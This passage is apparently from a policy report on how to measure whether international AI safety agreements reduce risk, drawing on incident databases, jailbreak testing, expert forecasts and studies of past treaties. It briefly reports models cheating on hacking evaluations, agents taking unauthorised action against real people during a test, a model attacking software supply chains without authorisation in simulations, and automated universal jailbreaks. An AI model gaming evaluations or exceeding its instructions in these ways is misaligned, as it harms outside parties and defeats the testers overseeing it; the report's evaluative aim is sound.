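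The OECD's total also includes things that few people would call harmful. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The monitor has two entries for this, both labelled hazards. In November, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator in response to the OpenAI agent's intrusion in June. The monitor lists the announcement as an incident, dated 10 November. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a government can raise the count by responding to a danger.

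Dividing the number of incidents by the volume of AI news is a partial correction. According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* describes the share as stable. Either trend is less alarming than the raw count. But if other AI news doubled, for instance during a stock market boom, the share would fall by almost half with no reduction in risk.

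Cooperation itself can distort the count, because one of its aims is to get more incidents reported:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported

Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and 20% are reported, so a database contains 20. Governments then agree to share warnings and to make companies report failures. The next year only 80 incidents happen, but companies and officials report 50% of them, so the database contains 40, twice as many as before, even though incidents fell by a fifth. The count would have fallen only if the share reported had stayed below 25%. Australia may soon provide a real example, since its new regulator is supposed to require rapid incident reporting.

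Evaluators can sometimes estimate what share of incidents is reported by comparing two databases, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and recatching animals. If one database has 50 incidents, another has 40, and 20 appear in both, the second contains 40% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, there were about 100. This works only if the two databases are compiled independently. The two existing databases both rely heavily on the press, so an incident that no journalist heard about will probably be missing from both, and the estimated total will be too low.

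Totals also mix different harms. In Atherton's summer batch, the largest group was fraud and impersonation, with 27 entries. The group covering AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse had only 11. An agreement on frontier AI that halved the incidents in that group would have reduced the total by less than 4%, so an evaluator should track the relevant group separately.

### What a quiet decade can show

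The worst harms that AI safety agreements are meant to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic, have not happened. This is only weak evidence that the agreements are working, as the table shows under the assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| Yearly risk of a catastrophe | Chance of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to exclude this risk with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 97% | About 1,000 |
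| 1% | 90% | About 300 |
| 2% | 82% | About 150 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 26% | 5% | 10 |

If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If an agreement halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten quiet years would rise only from 82% to 90%. An official who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should, after ten quiet years, be about 52.5% confident that the lower one is right.

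At 95% confidence, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 26%, and the three years since the Bletchley summit rule out only those above about 63%.

Waiting longer helps less than the table suggests, because the risk will change over time. A record from 2023 to 2053 would combine the dangers of very different systems. Researchers who study road accidents can compare thousands of towns instead of waiting for more years of data, but we have only one world in which to observe a global catastrophe. And if the catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone who examines the record will find that it hasn't happened, however high the risk was.

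Near misses are more informative than catastrophes because there are more of them. Suppose there is one near miss a year, and each has a 1-in-50 chance of turning into a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is about 2%. If an agreement halves the number of near misses, there will be about five in a decade instead of ten. But without any agreement, there would be five or fewer in a decade about 7% of the time by chance, so a fall to five would suggest that the risk had fallen without proving it. The evaluator would also have to assume that companies reported their near misses, and that the 1-in-50 figure was roughly right and did not change.

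### Measures that change sooner

An evaluator who can't wait for catastrophes can measure things that should make them less likely. The best recent data are on safeguards against misuse. A "universal jailbreak" is a technique that gets a model to help with many kinds of request it is trained to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's testers needed about 40 times as much expert effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model, but they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

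The effort testers need to break a model's safeguards tracks the risk of misuse only if attackers have no easier option. Open models may be an easier option, because users can remove their safeguards. According to UK AISI, two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the same is true of biology, stronger safeguards on a closed model delay a determined attacker by only a few months. The testers' effort also tracks risk only if attackers work as slowly as the testers did. In February 2026 the institute described an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and an attacker with a similar tool might need much less expertise.

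The danger also depends on what a model can do once someone gets past its safeguards. The models the institute tested completed 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. Suppose that better safeguards stop 90% of the attackers who used to get through, but a stronger model makes the remaining attackers 20 times as likely to succeed. The risk would double, even though an index of safeguards would show a large improvement.

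The *share of models tested before release*, used earlier to illustrate the Oslo-Potsdam formula, measures conduct. It tracks risk only if the tests detect dangerous behaviour and developers respond to the findings. The institute said in December 2025 that it had evaluated more than 30 models in two years. Calculating the share would also require knowing how many frontier models were released in that time and which of the models it evaluated were tested before release. Passing a test may also mean little, because the institute reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

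Testing can even add to the danger. During a routine cyber evaluation at the institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If testers run more such evaluations without securing them better, both the share of models tested and the number of accidents will rise.

*Testing time* is easy to count in days, but how much testers learn in a day can vary a great deal. The institute found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a month of testing on a small budget may reveal less than a week on a large one. It has also published a tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough, which lets testers learn as much in less time. The number of days would track risk only if budgets, methods and access stayed about the same from year to year, and if extra days still uncovered serious problems that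 developers then fixed. The number of serious problems that testers find in the final week might be a more useful figure, because finding several would mean that they stopped too early.

*Security against theft* means protecting the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its developer's controls. One could hire a team of attackers every year and record how long they take to reach a dummy copy of the weights. A longer time would mean less risk if real thieves used similar methods and nobody published an equally capable model. Counting known data breaches would be a poor substitute, because the most skilful thefts may go unnoticed and a breach may not involve the weights. For example, one of the OECD monitor's entries for November describes a breach at Anthropic that exposed data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts. That breach doesn't show how well the company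 protects its weights.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked other organisations' software supply chains without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models did. An evaluator who tracked only jailbreaks would miss this, because safeguards against misuse by users don't necessarily restrain a model that oversteps its instructions.

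### Asking experts how large the risk is

Experts can take all of this into account, but Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that they often rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes.

These guesses differ widely. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all specialists in relevant subjects, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting other events, put the chance at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The gap is probably wider than it would be in an ordinary sample, because the institute chose people who disagreed.

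Experience will not settle the matter soon. Spread evenly over 75 years, the two estimates come to about 0.3% and 0.0016% a year. The worried group should therefore put the probability of a decade without the event at 97%, and the sceptics should put it at more than 99.9%.

Small differences in a question can change what its answers mean. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked participants to predict what other people would conclude, rather than what would happen. Expecting 30% of experts to say that something happened is different from thinking it has a 30% chance of happening. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected to how the institute had presented the answers, and it revised its report.

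Risk estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 round of its LEAP panel, asked about an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. Another study by the Institute asked about an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. A change between two surveys is evidence of a change in opinion only if the same people answered the same question. LEAP is designed to follow its panel for three years, so it could eventually provide such evidence.

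To measure what an agreement achieves, forecasters would have to estimate the risk with the agreement and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study came close to this. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters, who estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 under different assumptions, including that AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts thought two kinds of measure together would bring the risk back close to its original level. Frontier developers would have to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the major economies would have to make synthetic DNA companies screen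 their customers and orders.

The experts were judging the measures, however, not an agreement to adopt them. Governments might sign and do nothing, or adopt the measures without signing. Suppose the measures would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.4%, and an agreement would raise the chance of their adoption from 30% to 50%. The agreement would then lower the expected risk by 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12 percentage points, a fifth of the reduction from the measures themselves. LEAP's 2026 round asked about AI catastrophes and, separately, about when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Asking for the catastrophe estimate with and without such a restriction would be a small addition, although a difference between the answers might not be due to the restriction, because the two situations could differ in other ways.

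### The same agreement with two scores

Groups that disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about any score for impact. In the table, both groups believe that an agreement has cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth. The first row has the institute's figures, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100 without the agreement | 20% | 0.12% |
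| Risk with the agreement | 18% | 0.108% |
| Lowest risk worth paying for | 5% | 0.10% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 2 | 0.012 |
| Oslo-Potsdam score | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The worried group thinks the agreement has removed about 170 times as much risk as the sceptics do, but gives it a much lower score. The sceptics see little left to gain, because they think an already tiny risk isn't worth reducing much further. If both groups thought the ideal was zero risk, they would both score the agreement at 0.10, and the score would not show that one group considers it hugely important and the other barely worthwhile. Averaging the groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% would not help, because the result is about 10%, which neither group believes.

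One argument for measurement is that people who disagree about the danger of AI can still agree on how long a jailbreak took. They could accept that testers needed 40 times as much effort, or that a government heard about an intrusion in 2 days instead of 84. Unlike a single score for impact, such figures remain comparable from year to year if the testers keep their methods the same.

This reply is correct but limited, because it abandons direct measurement of impact. To infer a reduction in risk from a jailbreak figure, a reader still has to decide how much of the danger comes from people misusing well-guarded models. A reader who worries mainly about bioterrorism may think the figure very important, while one who worries mainly about AI agents escaping human control will give it little weight and would learn more from how often agents exceed their instructions in tests.

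## What have measurements of other treaties found?

No AI agreement has a long record yet, but researchers have spent decades measuring what treaties on trade, pollution, human rights and weapons achieved. They often disagree, even about treaties with far better data than are available for AI.

### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of this research. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Steven Hoffman, who led the work at York University in Toronto (*Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to his colleague Mathieu Poirier (*Do International Treaties Work?*,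 Nautilus).

The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, or trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties were associated with measurable progress towards their aims, and some of the others may have done harm.

The team needed a common scale, because one study might measure exports in dollars and another the number of children in work. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, used z-statistics:

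z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is, so a high z means chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the effect may still be small. Suppose a human rights treaty and a trade treaty each improve outcomes by 2 percentage points, with standard errors of 2 points and 0.5 points. The first gets a z of 1 and the second a z of 4. Trade studies often have far more data, with yearly figures for every pair of countries, and that alone could raise their scores. The team also used meta-regression, which compares studies while allowing for differences between them, and this may have corrected part of the problem.

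There are also good reasons to think trade treaties really do work better. An exporter notices a new tariff at once, and its government can answer with a tariff of its own. When a government breaks a human rights treaty, the victims are mostly its own citizens, so other governments have less reason to respond. AI safety is somewhere in between. If one country lets its developers skip safety tests, other countries are in more danger, but they may not find out, and retaliating by skipping tests too would make no sense.

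The team also compared treaties with and without procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with larger effects. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement. It advises that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort they take. Lack of enforcement would then be a weakness of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and meetings.

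The advice is stronger than the evidence, which is a correlation. Governments decide whether to put penalties in a treaty, and they may accept them mainly when they already expect to comply. The definition of enforcement also matters. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the review's protocol, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. If naming and shaming counts, the G7 compliance scores are already a mild form of enforcement. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) reviewed 147 articles and concluded that success depends partly on having tools other than rules.

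The claims of harm deserve more doubt. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to the most harmful effects, and Down To Earth's *More harm than good* mentions a likely rise in child labour. But nearly every country joined that convention within a few years of its adoption in 1989, so there are hardly any non-members to compare with members. Better records could also explain part of any rise in child labour, as they can for AI incidents.

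The review reports an average, so some treaties outside trade and finance may have worked, and the team itself wants better and broader evidence. Hoffman also reports that studies of ratification found much smaller effects over the longer term, and that studies of entry into force found none. He thinks treaties work through social pressure and norms. But governments may also change their behaviour before they ratify, and a study that starts at ratification would miss that change. Political scientists have debated this problem in detail for an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule.

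### Who signs, and what signing changes

A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promises to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary payments, such as import bills and interest. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF offers no direct reward for it. The case suits measurement because researchers know whether each government restricted such payments in a given year, for up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997.

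Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that signing puts a government's reputation with investors at stake, so it tries harder to avoid restricting payments. She compared signatories with other countries, controlling for growth, currency reserves, use of IMF loans and other measured conditions, and found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

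von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that much of this was a selection effect. If the governments that sign are those that would have behaved that way anyway, the treaty gets credit for their existing intentions. The IMF makes this likely, because it usually encourages countries to sign only after they have cut their restrictions. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%.

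Controlling for growth or reserves doesn't remove unmeasured differences between governments, such as their commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a government signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signatory does. Each equation has a term for factors missing from the data. If the factors that make a government more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict payments, the terms for signing and restricting are negatively correlated, and an ordinary comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect. Among signatories, she found a correlation of −0.53.

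After this correction, signing still made a government 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions. From the second year on, signing made almost no difference. Von Stein attributed between 31% and 95% of the standard estimate to selection, depending on the year.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that the governments that sign a treaty may already be committed, and the treaty can still hold them to that commitment later. They added that a government may remove restrictions early because it intends to sign, so part of the change before signing could be an effect of the treaty. They also found that von Stein's model included a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable.

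When they removed her correction for selection but kept the rest of her model, the estimated first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between her result and the original therefore came from other choices, such as how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred to match similar countries. For each of 66 countries that signed, they compared the six years around the signature with 1,634 other six-year periods, looking for a country with the same recent record of restrictions and similar economic conditions. They also matched on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data.

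| Analysis | How it compares countries | Estimated reduction in restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw figures in von Stein | Signatories against all others, with no adjustment | 50 points (26% against 76%) |
| Simmons | Allows for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Also models unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches each signatory with a similar non-signatory | 24 points in the year after signing |

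Their criticism of von Stein's model is convincing, but their own result is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between countries that signed and countries that didn't. Signing probably had some effect, but its size is unclear even with three decades of data.

Even if von Stein were right, Article VIII could still be useful, because investors would learn from the signatures which governments were serious. Similarly, an AI pledge that attracted only careful developers would help customers identify them, even if it didn't make any developer more careful.

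Suppose developers in countries that sign an AI agreement submit 80% of their models for testing, and developers elsewhere submit 30%. If the signatories' figure was already 75% the year before the agreement, the agreement seems to have added very little. But some of those developers may have started submitting models because they expected the agreement. To check for this, an evaluator would need figures from before the negotiations began.

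### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which people used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The Protocol is the best-known case of researchers modelling what would have happened without a treaty. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, 2009) simulated an atmosphere in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated atmosphere had 67% less ozone than in 1980.

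The chemistry in this result is well established, since laboratories can measure how chlorine destroys ozone, but the 3% growth rate is a guess about human behaviour. From 1987 to 2065, growth of 3% a year would multiply production by ten, while growth of 1% would only roughly double it. The simulation also assumes no regulation at all, but a world without the protocol would still have had some, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

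James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) argued that the cuts governments made in the late 1980s, before the protocol required any, were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. If so, governments were already willing to do some of what the early protocol required. This is less plausible for the later amendments, which replaced a partial cut with a complete phase-out. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it. This gave those countries a reason to join, which is consistent with the review's finding on enforcement.

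The clearest benefit of having a physical quantity to measure came later. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, one of the main gases, after 2010, so their reports alone would have shown perfect compliance. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed from air samples that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 global emissions had dropped again.

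### Two answers on European sulphur

Helm and Sprinz gave the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur an effectiveness score of 0.39 out of 1, using experts' estimates of what countries would have done without the treaty.

Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova's *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) studied the same sulphur protocol statistically, allowing for the fact that countries choose whether to ratify. It found that the countries that ratified cut their emissions, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

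One of the two answers may be wrong. For example, the experts could have been too pessimistic about what governments would do without the protocol. But the methods also measure different things. If the protocol encouraged companies to develop cheaper filters, countries outside it could buy them too. Helm and Sprinz's score includes that benefit because it covers signatories and non-signatories together, while a comparison of the two groups misses it because both improve. The same could happen with AI if testing methods from one group of countries spread to developers elsewhere.

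The protocol's evaluators had unusually good data, but the baseline was still disputed. Governments reported national emissions in tonnes, and monitoring stations across Europe measured pollutants in the air and rain.

### Did a treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

Four countries have built nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and South Africa were not members when they built theirs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. Governments that wanted the bomb had an obvious reason to stay out, so a simple comparison of members and non-members could exaggerate the treaty's effect.

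Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) listed 13 quantitative studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of them found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for some governments being more willing to join than others, and concluded that the treaty reduces proliferation.

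Statistics may never settle whether the treaty has kept countries from building nuclear weapons. Very few countries have ever tried to build one, almost every country is now a member, and alliances or pressure from a superpower might explain the same restraint. Counting how many of the 13 studies found an effect doesn't help much either, because those that don't account for why some countries join and others don't could all share the same error.

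Inspectors can answer with more confidence the narrower question of whether members have diverted nuclear material that they declared. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh both. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. But Iraq was able to run a secret weapons programme as a member until 1991 because inspectors checked only what it had declared.

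### Which of these conditions AI meets

| What helped measurement | Ozone | European sulphur | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical quantity | Gases in the air | Tonnes emitted and deposited | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Computing power, which is only loosely related to danger |
| National reporting | Yearly production and trade | Yearly emissions | Declarations, which inspectors check | No common report on frontier models |
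| A known cause | Chlorine and bromine destroy ozone | Burning fuel releases sulphur | A bomb needs one of a few materials | Several possible causes, some disputed |
| Years of data | Ozone records from the 1920s | Several years before the protocol | Weapons programmes since the 1940s | A few years, with rapidly changing systems |
| Many parties | Nearly all countries, but few large producers | 25 countries | Nearly all countries, but few that want weapons | Very few countries with frontier developers |

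Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a physical quantity, because data centres use chips and electricity, which governments can measure. But two training runs of the same size can produce models that are not equally dangerous, and developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. Measuring it is a bit like weighing the coal a country burns without knowing the coal's sulphur content. It could still help governments check compliance with an agreement that limited the size of training runs.

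Governments could set up national reporting quickly. Each could publish a short yearly report stating how many frontier models its developers released, how many of those models independent testers examined before release, and how many serious incidents it reported to other governments. The ozone case shows why somebody should check these reports against another source, such as testers' logs or cloud companies' records. Governments should start before they negotiate the next agreement, so that its evaluators can compare later figures with earlier ones.

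Testers can run a 2024 AI model again with the methods of 2026, provided its developer has kept the weights and the old safeguards, whereas nobody can measure the air of 1980 with better instruments. A collection of old models would let evaluators create comparable figures for years in which nobody ran the right test. Retesting wouldn't recreate the conditions in which people used those models, so the figures would be better evidence about the models than about the harm they did.

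Establishing the cause of AI failures is much harder. Research could show how a particular failure happens, such as why AI agents exceed their instructions, which would make an agreement on that failure easier to evaluate. No single measurement could cover misuse, accidents and loss of control.

The shortage of parties will persist because few companies can afford to build frontier models. Evaluators could compare developers rather than countries, but the samples would still be small. Suppose ten developers sign a pledge, ten don't, and about half of all developers run some safety test. Even if the groups were otherwise identical, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of about 44 percentage points. The pledge would have to change the behaviour of nearly half its signatories before this comparison could reliably detect an effect.

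Politics will also affect which figures governments collect. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) compared seven treaties and found that evaluation is best understood as a political process that parties use to learn and to hold each other to account. Each government will want to count what makes it look good, such as incidents if it has few to report or tests if it has many testers. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a list of measures now, before the first results show which of them looks worst.

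## How can a change be traced to international cooperation?

A developer might start giving British testers early access to its models a month after its government signs an agreement on testing. Before crediting the agreement, an evaluator needs to know whether the developer made the decision before the signing. There should also be a link between the agreement and the decision, such as a manager who read the agreement and acted on it. The agreement has to explain the decision better than other causes, such as a new law or a worried customer. The evaluator also needs an estimate of what the developer would have done without the agreement.

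### Why AI is a hard case

There are few frontier developers, and even fewer countries host them, so the peculiarities of each case don't average out. If one of five leading developers starts delaying releases, the reason may be a new chief executive rather than international cooperation.

The arrangements also overlap, so when the same company policy satisfies several of them, nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed. By the spring of 2025, Microsoft had signed the Seoul commitments, was answering the G7's questionnaire and expected an EU code of practice. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) noted "significant overlap in core expectations" among the frameworks the company had dealt with, including on risk assessment and incident reporting.

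Domestic laws and pressure from customers often lead to the same changes as international agreements. A bank that buys AI services may ask for safety tests before any government does. A developer may also test its 2026 models more thoroughly than its 2024 models simply because the newer ones are more dangerous.

Because companies keep their deliberations secret, outsiders can see when a model is released but rarely learn why managers chose that date. Companies may also misstate the reason for a delay, citing technical problems when the real reason was safety, or the reverse.

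Agreements can also affect companies that never joined them. In 2024, 17 Chinese developers made voluntary safety commitments that *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) compares to those made at the Seoul summit. If the developers were copying the Seoul commitments, comparing signatories with non-signatories would miss part of the summit's effect, as may have happened with the sulphur protocol.

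### Six methods

| Method | Data needed | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | The same measure for many months on both sides of the start date | Crediting the agreement with a trend that had already begun |
| Difference-in-differences | The same measure for early and late joiners | Late joiners change before they join |
| Synthetic control | A long record for one member and for several similar non-members | No mix of non-members resembles the member |
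| Process tracing | Dated internal documents and interviews | Believing explanations that people thought of afterwards |
| Contribution analysis | Evidence for every step from agreement to result | Telling a plausible story without testing its rivals |
| Expert estimates | Separate estimates from informed people, ideally made before the result | Hindsight, or interests that the experts share |

A *before-and-after comparison* is the cheapest method, but a single figure from before an agreement starts can't show whether the outcome was already changing. Suppose that before the agreement, companies take an average of 40 days to tell a foreign government about an incident, and ten months after it starts they take 10. If the delay was already falling by 3 days a month, the whole 30-day drop would have happened without the agreement.

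*Difference-in-differences* removes changes that affect everybody. Imagine that countries join a testing agreement in two waves, in 2027 and 2029. Between 2026 and 2028 the share of models tested before release rises from 40% to 70% in the early countries and from 30% to 50% in the late ones:

effect = (70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 10 percentage points

Countries that join an agreement late are a better comparison for early joiners than countries that never join, because they also proved willing to join. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the agreement. If early joiners improved by 30 points and late joiners improved by 20 before joining, the estimated effect is 10 points. But if 8 of those 20 points came from preparing to join, the true effect is 18. Once the late joiners have joined, they can no longer serve as the comparison group.

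*Synthetic control* compares a member with a weighted mix of non-members. The economist Alberto Abadie and two colleagues used it in 2010 to study a tobacco control programme in California. They weighted other American states so that their combined cigarette sales matched California's before the programme, then compared the two afterwards. For AI, an evaluator might find that a mix of 60% developer B and 40% developer C matches developer A's record on outside testing before A joined an agreement. If B now allows testers 20 days with each model and C allows 10, the mix allows 16. If A now allows 25, that suggests the agreement added 9 days.

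The synthetic control method compares a member country with a weighted mix of non-members. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 100%, so the mix can't exceed the highest value among the countries in it. No mix of other countries could therefore resemble the United States, which has 75% of computing power. Using developers instead of countries helps a little. The usual check is to repeat the comparison for each non-member as if it had joined, and see whether the real member still stands out. With only nine non-members, though, the real member would show the biggest change by chance one time in ten.

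*Process tracing* follows a single decision step by step. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named its two most useful tests. A claim that fails a "hoop test" is rejected, and a "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false.

Take the claim that a joint test by several AI safety institutes made a developer delay a model. The developer must have received the result before it decided on the delay. If a dated email shows that the result arrived a week later, the claim is wrong, but if the result came in time, that proves little. Minutes of a meeting in which managers postponed the release because of the result would be close to decisive. The strength of any piece of evidence depends on a ratio:

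new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

If the claim starts at even odds, and such minutes would come to light in 30% of cases where it is true and 2% where it is false, finding them raises the odds to 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A press release thanking the institutes is much weaker evidence. If it would appear in 90% of true cases and 60% of false ones, it raises the probability from even odds to only 60%. Because minutes usually stay secret, not finding any would lower the probability only to about 42%.

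*Contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, suits results with several causes. The evaluator writes down each step by which an arrangement is supposed to work, looks for evidence of each, and tests other explanations for the result. For the International AI Safety Report, officials would have to read a finding, a ministry would have to rely on it in drafting a rule, the rule would have to pass, developers would have to change what they do, and those changes would have to reduce the danger. An evaluator who is 80% sure of each of these five steps, given the ones before it, should be only 33% sure of the whole chain. The method can show that a report contributed to a safer outcome, but not how much.

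When the data are too sparse for other methods, evaluators can *ask experts what would have happened*, as Helm and Sprinz did for sulphur. Former employees and regulators could estimate how likely each of nine companies was to publish a safety framework without the Seoul summit. An average answer of 40% would suggest that about three or four of the nine would have published anyway. The experts should answer separately, because one confident colleague can sway a whole group. It would also help to test their judgement on a few cases where only the evaluator knows the answer.

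### Did the Seoul commitments cause company safety frameworks?

The Seoul commitments suit these methods well because the 16 original signatories had a public deadline for their frameworks, the start of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

| Company | Published its framework | Signed the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | May 2024 |
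| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the summit | May 2024, as Google |
| Magic | Probably by September 2024 | Later |
| Naver | Probably between Magic and Meta | May 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | May 2024 |
| G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | Probably 3–10 February 2025 | May 2024 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025, as a draft | May 2024 |
| Nvidia | Between 10 February and the end of March 2025 | Later |

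Some of these dates are inferences. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024, and another 13 that had signed in Seoul. Only three of the 16 signatories had published by then, so the fourth company, almost certainly Magic, had not signed. Meta's date comes from AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). The dates for G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon assume that METR lists frameworks in order of publication, as it seems to. The same list already included xAI's draft but no framework from Nvidia.

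Three of the twelve companies published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have caused those three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) states that twelve companies published frameworks "following" the summit, which a reader could take to mean that all twelve were new.

Three companies published frameworks in the eight months from September 2023 to May 2024. At that pace, about four more would have done so by March 2025 without any summit. Nine more did, about five above that estimate. The estimate is rough because three frameworks are too few to establish a trend, and a practice can spread faster once famous companies have adopted it.

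#### The deadline

The timing is the strongest evidence that the Seoul summit had an effect. Only Magic and Naver seem to have published safety frameworks in the first eight months after the summit. Then six companies published theirs in eight days, the last on the day of the deadline.

xAI's document looks like the work of a company in a hurry. In its draft, xAI (2025) gave its limits as "X%", with suggestions such as 15% or 50% in brackets, and promised to choose real ones later. The draft covered only future models that xAI had not begun to develop. It doesn't mention Seoul, but it is hard to think of another reason to publish an unfinished policy on that particular day.

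None of the other main possible causes set a deadline for that week. The second draft of the EU's code of practice, in circulation by January 2025, asked companies to adopt a safety framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office, but the final code appeared only in July. California passed its law on frontier AI in September 2025. In September 2024, the state's governor had vetoed an earlier bill that would have required safety plans. Customers may also have wanted frameworks, but they had no reason to want them all in the same week.

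These rival explanations could still account for why the companies were willing to write frameworks. A company that expected to need one for the EU within a year had little to lose by finishing it early. In that case, the companies wrote frameworks partly because of the EU code, but finished them when they did because of the Seoul commitments.

#### What the companies said

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the Seoul commitments the most credit, saying that the framework "has its genesis" in them. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents its framework as "in line with" the Seoul commitment, and Amazon describes its own as "consistent with" the company's endorsement of that commitment. These weaker phrases don't show that the commitments influenced the frameworks, because a company could have written a consistent framework without them.

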